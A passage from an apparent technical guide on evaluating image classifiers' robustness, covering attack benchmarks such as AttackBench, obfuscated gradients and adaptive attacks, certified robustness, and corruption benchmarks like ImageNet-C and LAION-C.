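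Testers can also get a curve from an attack with a fixed ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a binary search over ε for each image. If the attack works at 8/255 but fails at 4/255, the tester next tries 6/255. Each try requires a full attack, whereas a minimum-norm attack needs only one run.

The attack may miss the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, so the size it finds is equal to or larger than the true minimum. Measured accuracy on the tested images is therefore equal to or higher than the true accuracy at every ε. An estimate for all images also has sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way when 520 of 1,000 images survive the attack. Proofs of robustness give a lower bound on the true accuracy.

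### Testing the attacks themselves

Testing with a weak attack overstates a model's robustness, so it helps to know which attacks are strong. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Earlier papers had compared attacks on different models and with different amounts of computation. AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes, and kept the best alteration found within that limit.

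The researchers then built an ideal attacker for each model by taking, for every image, the smallest alteration that any attack had found. An attack's score, called its optimality, depends on how close its curve comes to that of the ideal attacker:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the point where the ideal attacker's curve reaches zero, and each $A$ is the area under a curve up to that point. In the linear example, the best curve has an area of 0.156 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.30. Suppose an attack finds the right distance for three cases but needs 0.25 instead of 0.20 for the case with a margin of 0.70. Its area is 0.169 and its optimality is 91%. An attack that finds nothing up to $\varepsilon_0$ scores zero.

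The σ-zero attack led under the ℓ0 norm, with scores of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. DDN, the attack on which Pintor and colleagues based FMN, led under ℓ2. Versions of Auto-PGD and an attack called PDPGD took the top places under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. No attack averaged 100%, so even the best attacks sometimes missed smaller alterations that others found.

The same attack's score could also vary widely between software libraries. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. The ART version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it spent its queries on repeats before it could try smaller values of ε. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2% and the version in the AdvLib library, which used a different default loss, scored 95.9%. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*,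 therefore advise testers to check an implementation before they use it. When a report gives Auto-PGD results, readers also need to know the library, the loss, the number of restarts and the query limit.

### Dividing a query budget among attacks

AttackBench scored attacks one at a time and gave each the same number of queries. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) then studied which combination of attacks gives the best result for a fixed number of queries. They used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They drew on seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, σ-zero and a version of Auto-PGD they adapted to seek the smallest alteration. Each attack could also target any of the nine most likely wrong answers, and five of the seven could run from five random starts. Each run could use at most 1,000 queries.

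For each model, they ran every attack in the pool and kept the smallest alteration found for each image, calling the resulting curve the attack frontier. It corresponds to AttackBench's ideal attacker and likewise misses any alteration that every attack in the pool misses. A score of 100% therefore means that an attack matched the whole pool, though smaller alterations might still fool the model.

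Running the whole pool on every new model would take too much computation, so they used 17 of the models to choose a less demanding combination and kept the other 13 for testing. Their procedure is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best next step without planning ahead. It starts with no queries for any attack. It then compares every way of raising one attack's allowance, in multiples of 100 queries, and picks the one that raises average optimality most per added query. Suppose 100 more queries for one attack would add 0.2 points, and 500 more for another would add 0.6. The procedure picks the 100 queries, because they gain more per query. It repeats this until the query budget runs out or no increase helps. This doesn't guarantee the best combination, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

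The researchers saved the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each tier contains the one below it, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query tier uses 800 queries for FMN, 800 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, most of them for random restarts.

The combinations worked nearly as well on the 13 held-out models as on the 17 used to choose them; average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points. Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised average optimality on the held-out models only modestly, from 97.83% to 98.94% under ℓ1, from 98.83% to 99.56% under ℓ2 and from 99.29% to 99.57% under ℓ∞.

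Scionis and colleagues compared the combinations with AutoAttack in two ways: by optimality over the whole curve and by accuracy at the standard ε for each norm. The table gives how many of the 13 held-out models their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on. The last column lists the models on which AutoAttack still did better at 12,000 queries, with C for CIFAR-10 and I for ImageNet.

| Comparison | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | AutoAttack better at 12,000 |
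|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve, ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | none |
| Whole curve, ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | C16 |
| Whole curve, ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | C18, I6, I8 |
| Standard ε, ℓ1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | C12, C16, I8 |
| Standard ε, ℓ2 | 13 | 13 | 13 | none |
| Standard ε, ℓ∞ | 4 | 5 | 5 | C4, C6, C18, I3, I6, I8, I9, I10 |

The 12,000-query combination has its clearest advantage over AutoAttack under ℓ2, where it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average at the standard ε. On model I3, it lowered accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack, so AutoAttack missed at least 48 breakable images out of 1,000.

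AutoAttack did better on most models at the standard ε under ℓ∞, the setting of RobustBench's best-known ranking. On five of the eight models it broke only one or two more images in 1,000, and the largest difference was only nine images, on I6. It also used fewer queries, averaging between 3,244 and 6,687 per image on those eight models.

The number of queries AutoAttack uses varies because it stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. With Croce and Hein's settings, an image that withstands all four attacks takes about 9,700 queries, over half of them from Square Attack. On a weak model, most images are misclassified early, and the average under ℓ∞ was as low as 192 queries per image.

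The whole-curve comparison slightly favours the new combinations. AutoAttack gives accuracy at only one ε per run, so the researchers ran it at ten values for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below the line between two points, the line overstates accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker. On C18 under ℓ∞ and C16 under ℓ2, the two methods differ by only 0.03 and 0.04 points of optimality, too little to call either better.

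A tester who needs one figure at the standard ε under ℓ∞ should therefore still use AutoAttack. For a whole curve, or for any test under ℓ2, the new combinations are better unless the model might hide its gradients. All seven attacks in the pool depend on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not test such models faithfully. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

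The tiers also allow testers to reject weak candidates early. Scionis and colleagues compared a candidate model after 4,000 queries with an established model after 12,000, and the candidate's accuracy curve was already lower at every ε. More queries could only lower it further, so they could drop the candidate after a third of the full 12,000 queries. But the established model's curve is also only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack, and a stronger attack might push it below the candidate's. Early rejection is therefore safe only if testers are willing to judge both models by the 12,000-query test.

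### How the ranking changes with ε and the norm

Scionis and colleagues used the whole curves to check how much a ranking depends on the chosen ε. They ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places over that range. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

Some of this reordering is expected, because the ranking approaches a ranking by clean accuracy as ε approaches zero, and defences often reduce clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞, the researchers found only one pair of models whose curves cross above the standard ε, so most of the reordering there presumably happens below it. A buyer who expects attacks of about the standard size or larger can therefore trust an ℓ∞ ranking more than the overall reordering suggests.

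The choice of norm can matter even more. To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues compared the area under each model's curve with that of a hypothetical model that, on each image, is as robust as the best real model. On CIFAR-10, model C6, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Model C8, trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranked first under ℓ1, third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th under ℓ∞.

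The area under the curve of accuracy against ε is convenient for ranking models, but it averages over values of ε that may not matter to a particular user. Two models could have the same area even if one does better against tiny changes and the other against large ones. If the threat model already sets a norm and a value of ε, testers should compare the models at that point on the curve. The curve beyond that point shows how much accuracy would fall if the attacker could make slightly larger changes than the testers assumed.

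## Checking that a good attack score is real

A model can score well under attack because few harmful alterations exist within ε, or because the attack failed to find them. Some defences raise the score only by causing attacks to miss these alterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies a common cause, obfuscated gradients, in which the defence does not remove the harmful alterations but hides or distorts the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow to find them.

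### How a defence can make attacks fail

The linear model with four test cases shows how easily this happens. At ε = 0.1 an attacker can flip two of the four cases, so its adversarial accuracy is 50%. Suppose the developers add a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.01. The output then changes in small jumps and is flat between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore never leaves the starting point, and the model scores 100%. But moving the inputs by 0.1 in the right directions still flips the same two cases.

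The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model forward unchanged, but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth function when calculating the gradient. For the rounded linear model, this function can return its inputs unchanged. The gradient is then 1, −2 and 0.5 again, and PGD works.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros). Its developers had combined it with adversarial training (training on attacked images) and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model weaker.

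Developers can also break gradients by accident. JPEG compression involves rounding, so a camera that compresses its frames can block a simple gradient attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a defence that took the logarithm of an exponential. Mathematically, this leaves a number unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once they removed this step.

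Defences that change the image or the network at random on every run cause a different problem, because the gradient from one run can be a poor guide to the next. Attackers get round this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten of ten runs.

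Very long calculations can make gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to "clean" each picture before classifying it. Its developers thought it was impractical to attack the whole process and reported 46% accuracy. The BPDA attack skipped the cleaning step when calculating gradients and reduced accuracy to 9%.

A gradient can also be correct but useless to an attacker. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient describes it only very close to the current image. The developers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 randomly altered copies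 of the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. This takes at least two million queries per image, more than 160 times the largest budget that Scionis and colleagues tested. But Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power, since a model is not more robust just because it takes longer to break.

### Warning signs

Most of the signs below come from Athalye and colleagues.

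| Sign | Why it suggests a failed search | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy levels off above zero as ε grows | With a large enough ε, an attacker can turn any image into any other | Plot accuracy up to a very large ε |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Gradients give an attacker extra information | Run Square Attack or a similar attack until it stops improving |
| One big step beats many small ones | The longer search has got stuck | Add random restarts, and try other losses and step sizes |
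| Random changes break images that PGD can't | A working gradient search should find these failures too | Try 100,000 random points within ε |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The attack stopped too early | Add more of both until accuracy stops falling |
| The same input gets different answers | The gradient from one run is unreliable | Average the gradient over many runs |

The thermometer defence showed the second sign from the start. Images altered to fool a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' own gradient attack reduced it only to 80%.

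The test at a large ε is easy to run. If an attacker may change each pixel of a greyscale image by half the brightness range (ε = 0.5), every image can become the same flat grey, and no model can do better than guess. One MNIST defence still had accuracy above zero when its developers attacked it at that ε. Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks were weak. They tried random changes at a smaller ε of 0.3, and accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand tries. The defence also used randomness, and it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the defence got it wrong. At a 5% error rate, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one mistake.

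A model can show none of these signs and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test, which it is not. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a defence that tried to detect altered images by adding noise and measuring how much the model's scores changed. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%, and nothing in their tests looked clearly wrong. But the standard attacks they had used produce images on which the model is either unusually confident or unusually close to changing its answer, and both are easy to detect. When Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the model's raw scores matched those for an ordinary image of another class, detection fell to 17% or less, depending on the version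 of the defence. It fell to zero when they also averaged over the noise.

This was an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping such attacks simple. The attacker should include every part of the defence in the gradient calculation where possible, work out which part matters most, and choose a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success. EOT alone had not broken the noise detector, because the detector's developers had used it with the wrong loss.

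### Broken defences since 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were presented, without proof, as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

Developers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Yet they got past all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. Many developers had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without changing it to suit their own.

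*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews similar problems in later work. Researchers broke defences that clean images with diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. Earlier tests of these defences had calculated the gradients wrongly and sampled too little of the randomness. The paper also cites a finding that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some settings, so adversarial training does not guarantee an accurate score.

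AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of image defences from published research and 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the paper and the code, and must produce altered images that fool the defence. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best group of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the research implementations.

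| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 was barely better than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but more than twice as good on real research code, so exercises are a poor guide to what an agent can do. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents probably do better. Developers can now ask an agent to attack a defence before they publish it. A successful attack reveals a weakness, though possibly in their code rather than in the method. The defence still needs an expert attack if the agent fails.

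### A corrected score

RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, shows how a better-suited attack can change a result. One entry, MeanSparse, adds a step to an adversarially trained model that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. Small changes to those values then have no effect, so the gradient through them is zero.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
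|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| With MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to raise accuracy by 2.11 points under AutoAttack. When Auto-PGD uses BPDA to get past the added step, accuracy drops to 42.25%, which is 0.41 points below the original model's. The apparent gain disappears, though the remaining difference is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm.

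RobustBench has a column for warnings that AutoAttack may be unreliable, and it contains none for MeanSparse. Yet MeanSparse is one of only four models, out of 38 in the April 2026 ranking, whose best known accuracy is below their AutoAttack score. For the other three, the difference is 0.11 points or less. The rarity of such gaps is only partly reassuring, because the two figures also match when nobody has tried a better attack.

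### Proofs as a lower limit

An attack gives an upper limit on adversarial accuracy, and a proof gives a lower limit. Certified accuracy counts only the images that the model provably classifies correctly under every allowed alteration, so a defence can't raise it by hiding gradients.

Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, can provide such a guarantee for almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose that answer wins a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. Then no alteration with an ℓ2 size below

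$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, it is 1.28, and the radius $R$ is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a straight boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side of that boundary, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from it. Moving the image to the boundary leaves half the copies on each side. With a boundary of any other shape, the correct answer loses no more votes when the image moves the same distance.

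Nobody can try every noisy copy, so testers estimate $p$ from a sample and use a cautious lower value. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same answer, testers can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.55. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the system must classify many copies of each input when it is in use. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it makes the copies harder to recognise.

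An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 gives little protection when an attacker can change every pixel. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and changing each by ε produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 55ε. The radius therefore covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 2.9/255, well below the usual 8/255. For an image with 150,528 values, a common size for ImageNet models, the limit is about 0.4/255.

Formal verification analyses the network itself to calculate the range of outputs it could produce from all allowed versions of an image. If the right answer has the highest score throughout that range, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image.

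Simple ranges are often too wide for a proof to succeed. Suppose an input $x$ can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, two internal units calculate $2x$ and $x$, and the answer is right if $2x-x-0.05$ is above zero. The first unit ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. A verifier that treats them as unrelated gets a lowest possible score of 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.05 = −0.05, so it can't prove that the answer is always right. If it splits the input range at 0.3, the lowest possible scores for the two halves are 0.05 and 0.15, and the proof succeeds. This method is called branch and bound. Better verifiers also track how the units depend on the input, which gives tighter ranges and requires fewer splits.

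Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, followed by vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Eight teams competed the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

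The largest network in the 2026 tasks had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. But some of its 18 tasks allowed changes to only one pixel, and a task can be on the list without any tool having solved it. Networks for CIFAR-100 had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000, and their tasks used an ε of 1/255. One set of tasks, on camera movement in indoor robots, would interest the cart's developers, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

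Developers can train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image and ran out of time on some. The share of images proved robust is a lower limit on adversarial accuracy, and adding the images that timed out gives an upper limit.

| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved | Out of time | Upper limit |
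|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 8/255, the proofs determine adversarial accuracy to within about 1.3 points, which no attack could do alone. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust than the other network. Making these networks' robustness provable greatly reduces their accuracy. By comparison, the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the AutoAttack figure is only an upper limit on their adversarial accuracy.

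Verifiers can have bugs too. Talluri cites a study that found errors in three established tools, and the competition now includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an image very close to the boundary can get different answers on different software.

### The cost in clean accuracy

If a cart always answers "stop", an attack can't change its answer. In the first warehouse, where a fifth of frames call for a stop, its accuracy would be 20% with or without an attacker. Real defences are far better than this, but they usually make models less accurate on ordinary images. Readers can't judge how much accuracy a defence loses without the score of a comparable model trained normally.

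*VanillaBench* supplies those comparisons for 186 models from RobustBench. The table shows how many points lower, on average, the robust models score than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* used a similar network design when no score could be found for the same one, and the last column excludes those cases.

| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Gap, same or similar design | Gap, same design only |
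|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 |

None of the 184 models with a match beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

The 17.47-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. *VanillaBench* puts MeanSparse 20.21 points below its counterpart, which implies that the counterpart scores 95.34%. But 95.34% is the score *VanillaBench* gives for that design on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network of a widely used design gets 80.75%. The 13.96-point figure avoids this problem but is based on only ten models.

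Other comparisons may understate how much robust training lowers accuracy. Some of the robust models were trained on extra data, in some cases 50 million synthetic images, and an ordinary model trained on the same data might also have scored higher.

The accuracy a defence loses on ordinary inputs affects whether it is worth having. In the earlier calculation for the cart, a hardened model that lost four points on ordinary frames would be more accurate overall than an unhardened one if attackers altered more than about 15% of frames. If it lost 7.59 points, the CIFAR-10 average, and still scored 75% under attack, that threshold would rise to about 25%.

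## Measuring resilience to noise, wear and rewording

Most altered inputs come from ordinary conditions, not an attacker. A camera lens gets dusty or scratched, a lamp flickers, or two people ask a chatbot the same question in different words. Testers apply a fixed list of such changes instead of searching for the worst one, so each altered input needs only one query. The best-known set for images takes 75 queries per image, while AutoAttack can take thousands.

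### Building a set of alterations

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by altering the standard test images of ImageNet. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type comes in five severities. Where possible, the alterations vary at random, so no two images have the same fog pattern.

A test set needs this variety because a remedy for one type of corruption can worsen results on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from every image before ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified it. The network's overall score on ImageNet-C got worse, probably because the cleaning also erased fine detail from images that had no noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 types, and supply four others, including mud or rain on the lens, for use during development.

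The file format can also alter test images. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. A similar test set should save altered and unaltered images in the same way, or some of the measured drop in accuracy will come from the compression.

For the cart, the testers could base the severities on wear they can observe, such as the dirt on a lens after one, two, four, six and eight weeks without cleaning. They then need to check that several people who have not seen the original frames can still label the altered ones correctly. Suppose these people get 97% right at the first three severities, 85% at the fourth and 55% at the fifth. If half the frames call for a stop, guessing gives 50%, so the fifth severity no longer tests whether a model can recognise anything.

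### The formulas for corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the five error rates for each corruption and divide by the same sum for a reference model. They used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, but any model will do. The result is the corruption error (CE), and its average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE):

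$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

An mCE of 80% means that, averaged over the corruption types, the model makes 80% as many errors as the reference model. A model can earn a low mCE just by being accurate on ordinary images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the error on unaltered images, which leaves only the errors that the corruption added:

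$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

The relative mCE is the average over all corruption types. The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so a programmer could easily subtract the clean error once instead of at every severity. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, subtracting it once gives about 83%, whereas the published figure of 104% comes from subtracting it at all five severities.

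The two averages can rank models in opposite orders. In this invented example, the testers compare two candidate models for the cart against an old reference model, using two corruptions at three severities. All figures are error rates.

| Model | Clean frames | Fog, severities 1 to 3 | Glare, severities 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 20%, 30%, 40% | 12%, 20%, 28% |
| A | 3% | 10%, 19%, 34% | 7%, 14%, 24% |
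| B | 8% | 15%, 24%, 33% | 11%, 16%, 21% |

Under fog, the reference model's errors add up to 90, A's to 63 and B's to 72. Under glare, the sums are 60, 45 and 48. For the relative version, the testers subtract three times that model's clean error from each sum.

| | CE, fog | CE, glare | mCE | Relative CE, fog | Relative CE, glare | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63/90 = 70% | 45/60 = 75% | 72.5% | 54/60 = 90% | 36/30 = 120% | 105% |
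| B | 72/90 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% | 80% | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | 80% |

A has the better mCE because it makes fewer errors in total, while B has the better relative mCE because it loses less accuracy when conditions get worse. A buyer should normally care about total errors, since a measure of the drop alone favours weak models. But the averages give every severity equal weight. B makes fewer errors than A at severity 3 of both fog and glare, so it would be the better choice for a site where fog is usually thick.

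Real models can also rank differently on the two measures. ResNet-50 beats the smaller ResNet-18 on mCE, with 76.7% against 84.7%, but does slightly worse on relative mCE, with 105.0% against 103.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet came from better accuracy in general. Some other networks of the time improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

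The choice of reference model also affects the result, because dividing by its error gives the most weight to the corruptions it handled best. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% under changes of brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. One extra point of error under brightness therefore raises a model's mCE 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise. In the relative version, the denominators are 13.0 and 48.8 points, so the extra point under brightness counts almost 3.8 times as much. Testers who know how often each condition occurs on site can instead weight plain error rates by those frequencies.

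### Answers that change from frame to frame

A camera on a moving cart produces a stream of similar frames, and an answer that keeps switching between "stop" and "go" is a problem in itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second collection, ImageNet-P, to measure this. It turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames that change a little at a time, for instance by sliding the picture one pixel sideways. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring pairs on which the model's answer changes:

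$$\mathrm{FP}_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by the reference model's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten types of change. When the scale of the picture changed slightly, ResNet-18 gave a different answer on 15.6% of neighbouring pairs and AlexNet, the reference model, did so on 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate for this change is 66%.

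Flip probability can mislead unless accuracy is reported with it. Suppose a person stands in view for 31 frames, so "stop" is the right answer on every frame. One model answers "go" only on frame 15. Its answer changes twice in the 30 comparisons between consecutive frames, so its flip probability is 6.7%. Another model answers "stop" on the first frame and "go" on the other 30. Its answer changes once, so its flip probability is 3.3%, even though it would have hit the person.

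For noise, where the frames have no natural order, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every frame with the unaltered first one. Under this rule, the cart that hits the person scores 100% and the one with a single slip scores 3.3%. Testers could use the rule for the cart too, as long as the right answer stays the same throughout the sequence.

Flip rates and corruption errors can also rank real networks differently. VGG-19, an older design, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

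### Corruptions that models have already seen

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions as long as developers trained them only on the mostly clean photographs of ImageNet. Developers now train many image models on collections such as LAION, whose hundreds of millions or even billions of web pictures include many that are blurred, noisy, snowy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found close matches for the ImageNet-C corruptions just by searching LAION for their names. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model can handle new kinds of damage, or only that its training data included these kinds.

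Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five severities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, 273 in each of 16 broad classes such as "dog" or "boat", producing about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, showing them each image for 2.5 seconds and then giving them 2 seconds to pick a class.

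The accuracy figures in the table are for one large model trained on LAION, before and after further training on images with these same distortions. The last column compares the best model with the best person.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Before | After | Best model and best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
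| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but people ahead at the highest severity |
| Glitched | Shifts strips and colour channels sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
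| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |

Before the extra training, the same model got 99.8% of the unaltered images right. LAION-C also separates models better than older tests. Across nine models trained on LAION, the standard deviation of their scores was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common tests of unfamiliar images.

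LAION-C's difficulty is weak evidence that it is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, because an image can also be hard when the distortion has destroyed it. Li and colleagues also provide more direct evidence by measuring how far each test set lies from LAION, using a standard distance between the image features that a neural network extracts. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

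A few years earlier, people easily beat the best models on tests like this. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. But the time limit may have held the people back, and the models seem to work differently from people. Li and colleagues compared which images people and models got wrong, and the overlap ranged from 0 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. The distortions are also deliberately artificial, so a high score doesn't guarantee good performance in a real warehouse.

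### Severities that hide the object

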